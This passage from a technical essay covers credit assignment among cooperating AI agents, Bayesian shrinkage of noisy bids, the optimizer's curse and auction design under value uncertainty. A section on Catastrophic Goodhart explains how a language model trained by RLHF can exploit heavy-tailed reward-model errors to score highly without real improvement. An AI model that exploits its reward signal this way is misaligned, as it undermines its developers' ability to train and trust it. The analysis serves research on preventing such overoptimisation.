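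In some teams, a model's contribution can be estimated with no extra model calls. Ben-Gal and Tong study systems in which several models each propose an answer and a router picks one to use. Rewarding only the chosen model teaches models to get chosen, even when they add nothing. Suppose the router picks model 1 with probability 0.8 and model 2 otherwise, and both answers are correct. Model 1 receives 0.8 on average, although removing it would not change the team's reward. Ben-Gal and Tong instead use rewards from ordinary training runs, weighted by the router's known probabilities, to estimate what the team's reward would have been without a given model. With nine models on GSM8K, a payoff based on this estimate led to faster learning than a shared reward and tolerated twice the learning rate. With three models, they found no clear difference, as one would expect if the benefit comes from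 removing other agents' noise.

All these experiments used small models on mathematics problems with checkable answers. A team that writes reports would need someone to judge them, and the judge's errors would add noise to every payoff.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is another way to credit agents. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time, and record how much each adds when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is the average of this amount over every possible order:

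φᵢ = average over orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S is the set of agents already present and v(S) is what they achieve together. If two programs can each do the same ten jobs, removing either one loses nothing, so a payoff based on removal gives both of them 0. The Shapley value gives each 5. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) uses this property to reward one model's several attempts at a problem, so that attempts with the same reasoning share the credit equally.

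Shapley values add up to the team's total, which is useful for dividing a bill but not required for training. They are also not generally factored. Suppose program 1 can either process jobs or prepare data for program 2.

| Program 1's move | Program 1 alone | Program 2 alone | Both (G) | Shapley value of program 1 | Loss if program 1 is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process jobs | 10 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
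| Prepare data | 4 | 4 | 12 | 6 | 8 |

Preparing data raises the cluster's total by 2 jobs but lowers program 1's Shapley value by 2. Half of that value comes from what program 1 would do alone, which is irrelevant when program 2 is always there. Only the order in which program 1 joins last measures its effect on the actual team.

Ben-Gal and Tong show that this bias disappears if v(S) averages over what the absent agents would usually do instead of deleting them. Every term in the Shapley value then has the correct expected gradient, and so does their average. The payoff is aligned on average but not factored, because it can still rank two moves wrongly against a particular set of moves by the others.

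The number of evaluations is a further obstacle, since ten agents form 1,024 possible groups and 20 form more than a million. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes computing exact values for small groups and using randomly sampled orders of agents for larger ones. With ten agents, 50 sampled orders could still require several hundred evaluations for each task.

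*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) starts from the Shapley formula but calculates the loss from masking one agent at a time. Its teams, each with a planner and several workers that use tools, averaged 32.6 over four benchmarks, against 30.8 for the best earlier method. The payoff also includes rewards for correct answers and valid tool calls, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the credit rule.

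The rule has two weaknesses. If later messages that used a worker's answer remain after the worker is masked, the subtracted term depends on that worker's own move. Also, the planner earns the average of its workers' positive credits, so this part of its payoff is higher for plans that fail if any one worker is missing than for equally accurate plans with a backup.

### Signs of failure

An operator who trains agents on estimated payoffs should keep measuring G itself, because the estimates can look good even when the system isn't improving.

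| Sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs rise but G stays flat | The error in the estimate depends on the agent's move | Repeat the alignment audit on the trained agents, using measured G |
| Learning stalls early | The model is accurate only for the agents' usual moves | Try some random moves and compare predictions with results |
| Several agents' payoffs stay near zero | They duplicate each other, or later agents ignore them | Remove two agents at once; swap a message and see if the next agent's output changes |
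| The ranking of moves changes with each new estimate | Too few re-runs | Split the re-runs in half and compare the two rankings |
| Re-running an unchanged move gives a different average reward | Something that affects the result is missing from the record | Compare the recorded inputs with everything the agents can read |
| A router picks one agent more often but answers don't improve | The agent earns its payoff by being chosen | Remove the agent and measure the team's reward |

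Agreement between two halves of the re-runs shows that the estimates are repeatable, but they can still be wrong if both halves omit the same hidden input.

When the baseline is the average over the agent's own moves, rising payoffs have to be interpreted differently. If the reward model is accurate, the payoff averages zero at each step however good the agent becomes, because the baseline rises with the agent. If the average stays above zero in Castellini and colleagues' method, the model is predicting too little reward for the moves the agent now favours. In COMA, the critic estimates both the value of the chosen move and the baseline, so the payoff averages zero even when the critic is badly wrong. The operator therefore has to check the critic by comparing its predictions with the rewards that followed.

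## Correcting noisy valuations before acting on them

The operator can choose its own programs' payoffs, but not how much a team values a block. Either the team or the operator can still correct a noisy report before the mechanism uses it, and doing so improves the learning term in the central equation. The right correction depends on how much values differ between teams and on how reliable the estimate is.

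### Separating value from noise

Suppose the teams' true values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ_v. This is the prior, meaning what one would believe about a team before seeing its estimate. The estimate is r = v + n, where v is the true value and n is normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ_n, independent of v. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible v, given r, is proportional to

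exp[−(v − μ)² / 2σ_v²] × exp[−(r − v)² / 2σ_n²].

The first factor favours values near μ, and the second favours values near r. Their product is another normal curve, and its mean is

μ + k(r − μ), where k = σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_n²).

This formula gives the posterior mean, where k is the share of the variance in estimates that comes from real differences between teams. It keeps that share of an estimate's distance from the average and discards the rest as noise, which is why statisticians call it shrinkage.

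Team C's nightly reward had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, and one bad night led it to report 2. Suppose a block is worth 6 to the average team, with a standard deviation of 2. After one night, k is 4 / (4 + 9), or 0.31, and the corrected value is 4.8. C needed to report more than 3 to win its block, so it would have won with the corrected value. If C had averaged 2 over nine nights, the noise variance would be 1, k would be 0.8, and the corrected value would be 2.8.

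Shrinkage helped C because C had been unlucky, but it would hurt a team whose block really was worth 2. Across all teams, it reduces the average squared error of a one-night estimate from 9 to 2.8.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Estimates are unbiased if repeated estimates of the same value would average to that value. Even unbiased estimates may not be right on average when they are picked for being the highest.

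To see why, let option i have the highest estimate and option j the highest true value. Option i's estimate is at least as high as j's and its true value is no higher, so i is overestimated by at least as much as j. The true values alone determine which option is j, so the noise in j's estimate averages zero. The overestimate of i therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if noise ever leads to the wrong choice. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that the chosen option's true value can fall well below its estimate.

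They illustrated it with three options whose estimates have a noise standard deviation of 1. If all three are really worth zero, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, but more slowly than they first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced most of their figures after a reader found an error in the simulation:

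| Gap between true values | Chance of picking the best option | Disappointment, 2006 figure | Disappointment, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

With a gap of 2, someone who picks the best option 92% of the time will still be disappointed by 0.21 on average, four times the original figure.

Smith and Winkler propose ranking the options by posterior mean. If the prior and the noise level are right, options with a posterior mean of 60 have true values that average 60. This remains true when 60 is the highest posterior mean, because the calculation already takes all the estimates into account. Another remedy is to measure the chosen option again. The new estimate was not used to make the choice, so selection does not bias it.

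### Ten bidders for one block

Suppose ten teams want a single overnight block. Their true values have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the noise in their estimates also has a standard deviation of 10, so k is 0.5. These numbers, like those in the examples below, are invented. The estimates have a standard deviation of √200, or 14.1. The highest of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the second highest is 1.00 above it.

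| Quantity | Average |
|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 71.8 |
| True value for the team with the highest estimate | 60.9 |
| Highest true value among the ten | 65.4 |
| Second-highest estimate | 64.2 |
| Second-highest estimate after correction | 57.1 |

In a second-price auction, which is the VCG mechanism for a single item, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all the teams bid their raw estimates, the winner pays 64.2 for a block worth 60.9 and loses 3.3. VCG's guarantee against a net loss does not apply, because the teams do not know their values. If they bid their posterior means instead, the winner pays 57.1 and gains 3.8. The winner can still lose on a particular night, but not on average.

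The same team wins in both cases, because the correction shrinks every estimate by the same proportion and leaves the ranking unchanged. The correction therefore only moves 7.1 from the operator to the winner. It doesn't reduce the 4.5 of welfare that is lost because the winner is often not the team with the highest true value. Better estimates would reduce that loss, to 1.6 if the noise had a standard deviation of 5.

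The correction can change the winner when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose one team's estimate is 70, with a noise standard deviation of 10, and another's is 66, with a noise standard deviation of 5. The first estimate shrinks to 60. For the second, k is 100/125, or 0.8, so it shrinks to 62.8. The second team should get the block even though its original estimate was lower.

On average, however, the improvement from such reversals is small. Over many choices between two teams with these noise levels, the winner's true value would average 54.4 without correction and 54.5 with it. If the less reliable team's noise had a standard deviation of 30, the averages would be 52.4 and 53.8. An operator who cares mainly about getting blocks to the right teams should therefore first look for teams whose estimates are far less reliable than the rest.

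### Bidders who do not know the prior

To calculate the posterior mean, a bidder must know whether its estimate is high or low compared with other people's. Compte and Postlewaite (2013), in *Simple Auctions*, doubt that bidders usually know this. Someone at an auction might decide a painting is worth $1,100 to them and have no idea whether other bidders value it more. Compte and Postlewaite therefore model bidders who subtract the same amount from every estimate.

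Compte and Postlewaite's bidders can face a winner's curse even when their private values differ, because a bidder is more likely to win when it overestimates what the item is worth to it. Economists usually associate the term with common-value auctions, in which the item is worth the same to everyone, as an oil field might be, and a high bid from someone else is evidence of that worth.

To find how much bidders should subtract from their estimates in a second-price auction, suppose they all subtract γ. A small change in one bidder's subtraction affects the result only when that bidder's estimate z ties with the highest rival estimate. A bidder who wins the tie pays z − γ for something worth z minus the error in its estimate, so its gain is γ minus the error. If the average gain at a tie were positive, the bidder would do better to bid slightly more, and if it were negative, slightly less.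 In equilibrium, γ must equal the average error of a bidder who ties for first.

Compte and Postlewaite credit a 2001 paper by Compte with studying how this bias changes with the number of bidders, and they cite it for the conclusion that bidders should be more cautious when there are more of them. The numbers from the ten-bidder example show the same pattern:

| Bidders | Winner's average gain if nobody corrects | Winner's average overestimate | Amount each bidder should subtract |
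|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| 10 | −3.3 | 10.9 | 7.9 |
| 20 | −6.7 | 13.2 | 10.5 |

With two bidders, a tie gives no reason to think that either bidder is too optimistic, so they subtract nothing. The winner's overestimate is larger than the recommended subtraction in every row, because a typical winner wins by some margin and has a larger error than a bidder who only ties.

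A bidder that knows the prior does not need the table. Its posterior mean for an estimate of 70 is 60 whether it has one rival or nineteen. If values and errors are independent across bidders, it learns nothing more about its own value from winning.

Bidders who know the prior shrink noisier estimates more, so their bids move closer together and competition reduces the winner's gain. If the standard deviation of the noise in the ten-bidder example rose from 10 to 40, this gain would fall from 3.8 to 1.3. With the fixed subtraction, noisier estimates spread the bids further apart, and the winner's gain would rise from 4.6 to 5.6. Compte and Postlewaite call the fall in the winner's gain "an unfortunate artifact of the standard model". Their criticism is convincing for a one-off painting, but less so for a cluster whose operator has records from hundreds of similar jobs.

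### Who should make the correction

A team usually knows more than the operator about how it made its estimate, and the operator usually knows more about other teams. If the team has a good prior, the simplest arrangement is for the team to report its posterior mean and the mechanism to use it unchanged.

The operator cannot assume that teams will correct noisy valuations before acting on them. *The Winner's Curse in Dynamic Forecasting of Auction Data* fitted an equilibrium model to eBay bids. It reports that bidders in common-value auctions lowered their bids by 6.03% because of the winner's curse, and that significantly fewer bidders allowed for it in private-value auctions. The evidence is indirect, because bids do not show what a bidder first thought the item was worth.

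If the operator makes the correction, it should ask for raw estimates and use the corrected values both to choose the winner and to set payments. In the example with estimates of 70 and 66, the second team wins and should pay 60, its rival's corrected estimate. Charging it the rival's raw estimate of 70 would make it lose 7.2 on average. When payments use corrected values, a team that accepts the operator's formula has no reason to misreport its raw estimate, but a team that knows something the formula omits does, like the earlier team that was confident its value was unusually high.

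Problems also arise if both sides make the correction. A team with an estimate of 70 would report 60, and the operator would reduce this to 55. If all ten bidders did the same, the winner would pay 53.5 instead of 57.1, at the operator's expense. With unequal noise, the wrong team could win. Suppose the noisier team's estimate is 76 and the more reliable team's is 66. One correction gives 63 and 62.8, so the noisier team should narrowly win. A second correction gives 56.5 and 60.2, so the more reliable team wins instead.

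The form should therefore state whether teams should report a raw or a corrected estimate. The operator can also check whether past reports were corrected by comparing them with what the blocks turned out to be worth. If true value rises on average by one unit for each extra unit reported, the teams already corrected their reports. If it rises by only half a unit, k is 0.5 and they did not. The check works even if the operator learns only the winners' values, provided that nothing about a team other than its report affected whether it won.

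### Learning the correction from past results

Subtracting the amount that past winners overestimated their values from every new estimate is a more obvious way to use past results, but it corrects too much. *Naive Calibration* (2022) studies decision makers who treat any average gap between past estimates and outcomes as a bias in the estimates, even though they have records for only some of the cases. In equilibrium, their corrected estimates are too low.

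Suppose a company approves any project worth more than its cost of 50, and that project values and estimates have the same distributions as in the ten-bidder example. The right policy is to approve every project with an estimate above 50, because its posterior mean is then also above 50. The company's records contain only approved projects, which are worth 5.6 less than their estimates on average. If the company subtracts 5.6 from new estimates, it approves only projects with original estimates above 55.6. Those are overestimated by 7.6 on average, so the company subtracts more next time. The correction settles at about 8.7. The company then approves 27% of projects instead of 50%, and it never collects the data that would show the additional rejected projects were worthwhile on average.

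Auction bidders who learned only from their wins could make the same mistake. In the ten-bidder example, they would subtract at least 10.9, the average winner's overestimate, when they should subtract only 7.9.

A mechanism may not be able to repair such errors. *Auction Design with Data-Driven Misspecifications* (Jehiel and Mierendorff, 2024) studies private-value auctions in which some bidders are fully rational and others form their expectations from the bids and realised values in past auctions. It shows that no auction is efficient in this setting when bidders' information is correlated. An operator who doesn't know which bidders are making the mistake cannot simply correct their reports.

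### A wrong prior, and one taken from the bids

Smith and Winkler's guarantee against disappointment assumes that the prior is right. If the true mean in the ten-bidder example is 60 but the operator believes it is 50, every corrected value is 5 too low. The ranking doesn't change, because all the estimates are equally reliable. When reliability differs, the winner can depend on the prior. The team with the less noisy estimate of 66 should beat the team with the estimate of 70 if the prior mean is below about 59, and lose otherwise.

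A mistake about how much values vary is just as serious. If the operator believes the standard deviation of values is 5, it will lower the winner's average estimate from 71.8 to 54.4, although the block is worth 60.9. If it believes the standard deviation is 20, it will lower the estimate only to 67.4.

*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when people choose among funding opportunities with large, poorly understood uncertainties. The objection is fair when no similar cases exist, because the prior is then little more than a guess. But it doesn't justify using the raw estimate, because that amounts to assuming that values vary infinitely more than the noise does.

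A common compromise is a hierarchical model, which treats the prior mean as uncertain and revises it using all the estimates. Smith and Winkler used hierarchical analysis, as did a similar paper on decision trees published a year later, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by one of the later paper's authors. Suppose the operator thinks the prior mean is 50, give or take a standard deviation of 10. If the ten estimates average 60, the model moves the prior mean to 58.3. If the true mean is 60, the error in each corrected value falls from 5 to 0.8.

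This creates an incentive problem, because each bid now affects how the operator corrects the others. In the simplest version, the operator uses the average of the ten bids as the prior mean and keeps k at 0.5. If one team lowers its bid by 5, the average falls by 0.5 and its rivals' corrected values fall by 0.25. A team that is sure to win can therefore lower the price it pays by underbidding. The saving is small with ten bidders but would be larger with three.

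To discourage misreporting, the operator can leave the winner's own bid out of the average when setting its price. If all the estimates are equally reliable and each team accepts the average of the other bids as its prior mean, no team can gain by misreporting. If some estimates are more reliable than others, the winner may depend on which bid is left out, so a prior from earlier auctions is safer. But a team that expects to bid again might distort its current bids to influence the later prior.

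Ten bids are also too few to estimate how much true values vary. The operator would subtract the noise variance of 100 from the variance of the bids, which averages 200. About one time in eight, the variance of the bids would be below 100 by chance, and the operator would conclude that every team had the same value.

### When the noise has heavy tails

With normal values and normal noise, a higher estimate always means a higher expected value. This may not be true of other kinds of noise. Suppose a typing mistake adds 100 to one report in every 100, and everything else is as in the ten-bidder example.

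| Report | Posterior mean |
|---|---|
| 70 | 60 |
| 100 | 74.5 |
| 120 | 35 |
| 150 | 50 |

Correct reports of 120 are so rare that a typing mistake is much more likely, and the team probably meant 20. But an auction that used these posterior means would not be truthful, because a team with an estimate of 120 would do better to report 100. Asking the team to confirm its number would be better.

A related problem occurs with heavy-tailed noise, for which the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers an estimate U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error, and accepts only options with U above a threshold t. If X is heavy-tailed and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, raising t eventually brings the average V of the accepted options back to what it was with no selection,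 because ordinary options with enormous errors become far more common among them than excellent options. If extreme errors are rare enough, as they are with normal noise, and V has no upper limit, the average V instead rises without limit.

Suppose the true value V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the probability that the estimate's error exceeds x falls in proportion to 1/x³. If an agent accepts only estimates above a high threshold t, the average true value of what it accepts is roughly 3/t, or about 0.3 for a threshold of 10 and 0.03 for a threshold of 100. If the error were instead normal with standard deviation 1, a threshold of 10 would give an average true value of about 5.

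Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to produce responses that a learned reward model scores highly. Developers usually add a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's responses have moved from the original model's. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no penalty. For example, suppose the original model's chance of scoring above t is 1/t², so it scores above a million once in a trillion responses. Raising that chance to once in 10,000 adds at least 100 to the average score with a KL divergence of less than 0.002, even though the other 9,999 responses are no better than before.

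Light-tailed errors do not guarantee safety if they depend on the true value V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal, options with V between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all others have no error. Very high estimates then come almost entirely from the middling options. Kwa and colleagues state that the average V falls to 0 as selection gets stronger, but it actually approaches 1, because the best of the middling options need the smallest errors to pass the threshold. Stronger selection still stops helping.

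Later research has examined this dependence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had distinguished a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. For normal distributions, they find that the expected true value above a high threshold m grows in proportion to m, with slope

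(a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of true values, b the variance of the noise and c the covariance between them. If c is zero, this is k. With a = 100 and b = 25, the slope is 0.8 when c is zero, 0.94 when c is −20 and 0.73 when c is 20. An operator should therefore shrink high estimates more if the teams with the highest values also tend to exaggerate the most.

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that true values vary more than the noise, which keeps the slope positive. Without that assumption, the slope can be negative. If a is 100, b is 400 and c is −150, it is −0.25, so a higher estimate means a lower expected value. This could happen if teams with weak projects were by far the most optimistic.

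They also construct a heavy-tailed example in which the least valuable options tend to have the largest errors. As the threshold rises, the average true value falls to its minimum of zero, which is worse than choosing at random. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Raising the threshold tenfold divides the average value by 100 with one setting of the tail, and by 1,000 with a lighter tail. The example shows that the tail's weight alone does not determine the damage, though they chose its distributions for mathematical convenience.

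It is unclear how common heavy-tailed errors are in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, using up to 30,000 responses or random strings of text for each test, and found scores broadly consistent with light tails, which suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise describes widely used open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. To test a replacement for the KL penalty, its experiments had to use artificially heavy-tailed scores. When people type bids into a form, a misplaced decimal point could easily produce an extreme error.

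An operator with two independent estimates from each team can check for heavy-tailed noise by looking at the difference between each team's estimates, since the true value cancels. If a few differences are very large, the operator should select less aggressively or recheck the highest estimates before acting on them. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) takes a similar approach to choosing among a language model's responses, using the tail of each prompt's scores to decide how far to trust the highest ones.

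The operator could also cap the reports. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic result, but a cap causes other errors when true values are heavy-tailed. A stock-trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses. In the cluster, a job worth 500 to the company would count the same as one worth 90 if reports were capped at 90.

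## Choosing an auction rule for bidders unsure of their values

Even after a careful correction, a team may be unsure what a block is worth to it. It may know the probability of each possible value, or only a range. It may be able to pay for a better estimate, or the facts it needs may be in another team's records. The second-price auction and VCG work well in some of these cases and badly in others.

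### Bidding the expected value

In the example with two overnight blocks, A's job needs both and is worth 10, while B and C need one each, worth 7 and 5. Suppose now that C's block is worth either 1 or 9, with equal probability, and that C will find out which only after its job has run. (The numbers in the cluster examples are again invented.)

C should report 5, its average value. Its report affects whether it gets a block but not the price, which is 3. At any price p, C gains 5 − p on average by winning, so it wants to win exactly when p is below 5. A report of 5 achieves this whatever the others report. The same argument applies to VCG with many possible outcomes, because averaging an agent's net gain over its possible values replaces each value with its mean.

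Thompson and Leyton-Brown (2007) state the conditions for this result in *Valuation Uncertainty and Imperfect Introspection in Second-Price Auctions*. Bidders must be risk neutral, caring only about their average gain. Their values must be independent, and each bidder can investigate only its own value, so a bidder learns nothing new about the item's value by winning it. All investigation must end before the bidding starts.

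C's uncertainty about its value reduces welfare even though it gives C no reason to lie. When C reports 5, the blocks go to B and C, and their total value is 8 on half of all nights and 16 on the others, or 12 on average. If C knew its value, the operator could run A's job whenever C's was worth 1, and the average would be 13. No report by C can recover this loss of 1, because C lacks the information. On half the nights, C also pays 3 for a block worth 1.

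Risk aversion changes the best report. Thompson and Leyton-Brown credit a 2000 paper by Sandholm with showing that bidding the expected value is not a dominant strategy for risk-averse bidders. Suppose C minds a loss twice as much as it enjoys an equal gain. Winning at price b then has an average worth to C of

½(9 − b) + ½ × 2(1 − b),

which is zero when b is about 3.67. C should therefore report 3.67. It still has a best report that doesn't depend on the others, but the operator now sees a number below C's expected value. If B's block were worth 6 instead of 7, C would need to report more than 4 to win, so A would get the blocks and average welfare would be 10 instead of 11. The company runs many jobs and has no reason to share C's caution. It could offer C a partial refund after a bad night, but only if it can check how bad the night was.

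### When a team can pay to find out more

Suppose C can run a test before the auction that reveals its value. If the value is 1, C reports 1 and gets nothing. If it is 9, C wins and gains 6. C's average gain rises from 2 to 3, so C will run the test if it costs less than 1. The company also wants C to run the test in that case, because the test raises average welfare by 1, from 12 to 13.

The two figures match because VCG gives each agent a difference utility, so information that raises welfare raises C's gain by the same amount. *Information Acquisition and Efficient Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2002) shows that this holds in every setting with private values. VCG gives agents the right incentive to investigate beforehand and then picks the best outcome given what they learned.

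Each team's incentive is right given what the others do, but the teams may still fail to coordinate. Thompson and Leyton-Brown study two bidders in a second-price auction for an item that is worth 0 or 1 to each, with equal probability. Either can learn its exact value at a cost c. With c = 0.05, the averages are as follows:

| Who investigates | Bidders' gains | Seller's revenue | Total welfare |
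|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One | 0.20 for the investigator, 0.25 for the other | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.20 each | 0.25 | 0.65 |

A second investigation is wasted. If the first bidder finds that the item is worth 1 to it, the other cannot value it more, and if it finds a value of 0, the item should go to the other bidder. It is therefore best for exactly one bidder to investigate. This is an equilibrium whichever bidder does it, but the bidders have no way to agree on which one will. If they both choose at random, each investigates with probability 1 − 4c in equilibrium, which is 0.8 here. Both then investigate 64% of the time and neither does 4% of the time, so welfare averages 0.66.

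An operator could recover the missing 0.04 of welfare by announcing whose turn it is to investigate. Thompson and Leyton-Brown note that this signal would reduce the seller's revenue in this case, though they attribute that to there being only two bidders. A company that allocates its own machines should care more about welfare than revenue.

With more bidders, the number who investigate rises very slowly as investigation gets cheaper. When bidders don't randomise, it is

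min(n − 1, ⌊−log₂ c⌋ − 1),

where n is the number of bidders and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In a large auction, three bidders investigate at a cost of 0.05 and eight at a cost of 0.001, because each further investigation is worth half as much as the one before.

Bidders may also remain unsure of their values after investigating. In another of Thompson and Leyton-Brown's examples, two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each can find out for free whether their value is above or below one threshold of their choice. If neither randomises, one bidder chooses 1/3 and the other 2/3 in equilibrium. I calculate that this yields average welfare of 0.648, compared with 0.625 if both chose 1/2 and 0.667 if both knew their values exactly.

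 Two teams that can each afford one rough test should therefore not run the same one.

Bidders in a second-price auction may have no dominant strategy for deciding whether to investigate, because the value of investigating depends on who else does it. Thompson and Leyton-Brown also prove that no sealed-bid auction can make costly investigation a dominant strategy for an unlimited number of bidders unless someone subsidises the auction or bidders take part at an expected loss. With enough bidders, the total cost of investigating would exceed the most the item could be worth. If the operator instead offers the item to one team after another at a fixed price, each team can decide whether to investigate without considering its rivals.

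An ascending auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left, lets a team wait before paying for a test. C would learn nothing useful from a test if the price had already passed 9. Thompson and Leyton-Brown cite earlier research that found lower investigation costs and higher revenue in auctions with several stages. However, Rasmusen's *Strategic Implications of Uncertainty Over One's Own Private Value in Auctions* (2006) describes how rivals in open bidding may wait until just before a deadline to bid, so as not to prompt an uninformed bidder to examine its value. The operator can weaken this tactic by extending the auction after every late bid.

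### When another team's information matters

Private values are a poor assumption when teams bid for something new to all of them. Suppose two teams want a block on a new type of machine, and each has run a trial. A team's value for the block is its own need plus the results of both trials, but the team knows only its own need and trial result. The trials count equally for both teams, so the block should go to the team with the greater need.

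Suppose team 2's need is 3. Team 1 should win if its need is 4 and its trial result is 2, but lose if its need is 2 and its trial result is 4. In both cases, team 1 values the block at 6 plus a trial result it can't see, so it ranks combinations of price and chance of winning the same way. The same report is therefore best for it in both cases, and no payment rule can make it win in the first and lose in the second.

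The operator could make team 1 indifferent between two reports and trust it to pick the honest one, but only at isolated values. If team 1 were indifferent at a value of 6 between a report with a high chance of winning and one with a low chance, it would strictly prefer the first at 6.1 and the second at 5.9.

Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, prove a much more general result. The example above adapts one in their 1999 working paper of the same title, which traces it to Maskin. When agents have several independent pieces of information that matter to others, a mechanism can be both efficient and truthful only if a "congruence condition" holds. Roughly, an agent's information about two outcomes must affect its own values in the same proportion as it affects everyone's total. The condition holds for private values and in certain symmetric cases,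 but almost any small change to the symmetric cases breaks it. When it fails, no mechanism is both efficient and truthful, even if honesty need only be an equilibrium and subsidies are unlimited.

The impossibility result does not give the size of the welfare loss. Suppose needs and trial results are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 2. If the block went to the team with the greater need, the winner's expected need would be 1.13 above the mean. The operator can only rank the teams by need plus trial result, which reduces that figure to 0.80, compared with 0 for a random choice. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that full efficiency remains impossible even if each team's trial hardly matters to its rival, but the loss from this ranking would then be small.

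Efficiency is possible again if each team's information amounts to a single number that affects its own value more than its rival's. Suppose team 1's value is s₁ + ½s₂ and team 2's is s₂ + ½s₁, and each team knows only its own s. The team with the higher s should win. The operator can charge the winner what the block would be worth to it if its s equaled its rival's. If s₁ is 8 and s₂ is 6, team 1 wins a block worth 11 and pays 9. Team 1's gain from winning is s₁ − s₂, which is positive exactly when it should win, so it has no reason to misreport if team 2 is honest.

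The condition about team 2 matters when reports are noisy. If team 2 reports 7.5 by mistake, team 1 still wins but pays 11.25 for a block worth 11. Under VCG with private values, a rival's error can eliminate an honest team's gain but cannot make it lose money. Chung and Ely (2019) make the related point that earlier extensions of VCG to interdependent values had not been shown to be as robust as the original.

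Another solution is to delay the final payments. Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, observes that the impossibility results assume agents cannot observe what the chosen outcome is worth to them, and shows that an efficient mechanism exists when they can. In the cluster, the operator could allocate the block, let the job run, and then pay each team the value that the other teams report having received. Each team's total payoff would then equal the group's welfare, so each team would want the operator to choose the allocation that maximizes it. The weakness is that a team's report after the job doesn't affect its own payment, so the team has no reason to lie but also no reason to check the report for errors.

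Shared information also distorts the incentive to investigate. Bergemann and Välimäki show that with common values, no mechanism can in general achieve both efficient investigation and efficient allocation. For example, a team deciding whether to run a trial may ignore what the result is worth to its rivals.

### When a team knows only a range

A team launching a new product may have no sensible probabilities to average. Perhaps it asked three experts, got three different answers, and believes only that one of them is right. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2011), in *Knightian Auctions*, study auctions of a single item in which each bidder knows only a set of values that includes the true one. They measure a bidder's inaccuracy by

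δ = (highest value − lowest value) / (highest value + lowest value),

so a range of 90 to 110 has a δ of 0.1.

A dominant strategy now has to be best whatever the others do and whichever value in the range is the true one. This turns out to be too much to ask. Suppose the operator lets teams report ranges, and fix the reports of a team's rivals. Let the team win with probability q and pay p on average if it reports 90 to 110, and let the figures be q′ and p′ if it reports 91 to 111. If 90 to 110 is its honest report, it must do at least as well with that report at every value in the range, including 95:

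95q − p ≥ 95q′ − p′.

If 91 to 111 is the honest report, the opposite inequality must hold at 95, so the two sides are equal there. They are also equal at 105, for the same reason. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 10q = 10q′, so both reports have the same chance of winning.

The same argument applies to 92 to 112 and to every higher range. If ten teams all report 90 to 110, at least one of them has at most a 10% chance of winning, and its chance stays the same if it reports a range a hundred times higher. Chiesa and colleagues conclude that with n bidders, a dominant-strategy mechanism can guarantee little more than 1/n of the best possible welfare. An operator could get 1/n by ignoring the bids and picking a team at random.

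A weaker requirement is that bidders avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is undominated if no other strategy is at least as good in every case and better in some. Suppose a bidder knows only a range of possible values for the item in a second-price auction. Bidding above the top of the range, rather than at the top, changes the outcome only when the price is more than the item could be worth, so a bid at the top is better. Bidding below the bottom, rather than at the bottom, changes the outcome only by losing the item at a price below the least it could be worth, so a bid at the bottom is better. A bidder that avoids dominated strategies will therefore bid within its range, give or take a rounding unit, but this requirement doesn't determine where in the range it bids.

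The worst case occurs when the wrong team bids at the top of its range and the right team at the bottom. Suppose team 1's range is 81 to 99 and team 2's is 99 to 121, both with a δ of 0.1. Both bid 99, and team 1 wins the tie. If the block is really worth 81 to team 1 and 121 to team 2, the auction achieves 81/121 of the best possible welfare, or 0.67. In general, the guarantee is about

((1 − δ) / (1 + δ))².

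Chiesa and colleagues prove that no deterministic mechanism can do noticeably better, even if the designer knows δ. A randomised one can. In the example, a coin toss between the two tied teams would give an average of 101, or 0.83 of the best. Their randomised mechanism uses δ to decide the chances of winning and guarantees

((1 − δ)² + 4δ/n) / (1 + δ)².

| δ | Range around 100 | Second-price | Randomised, 2 bidders | Randomised, 10 bidders |
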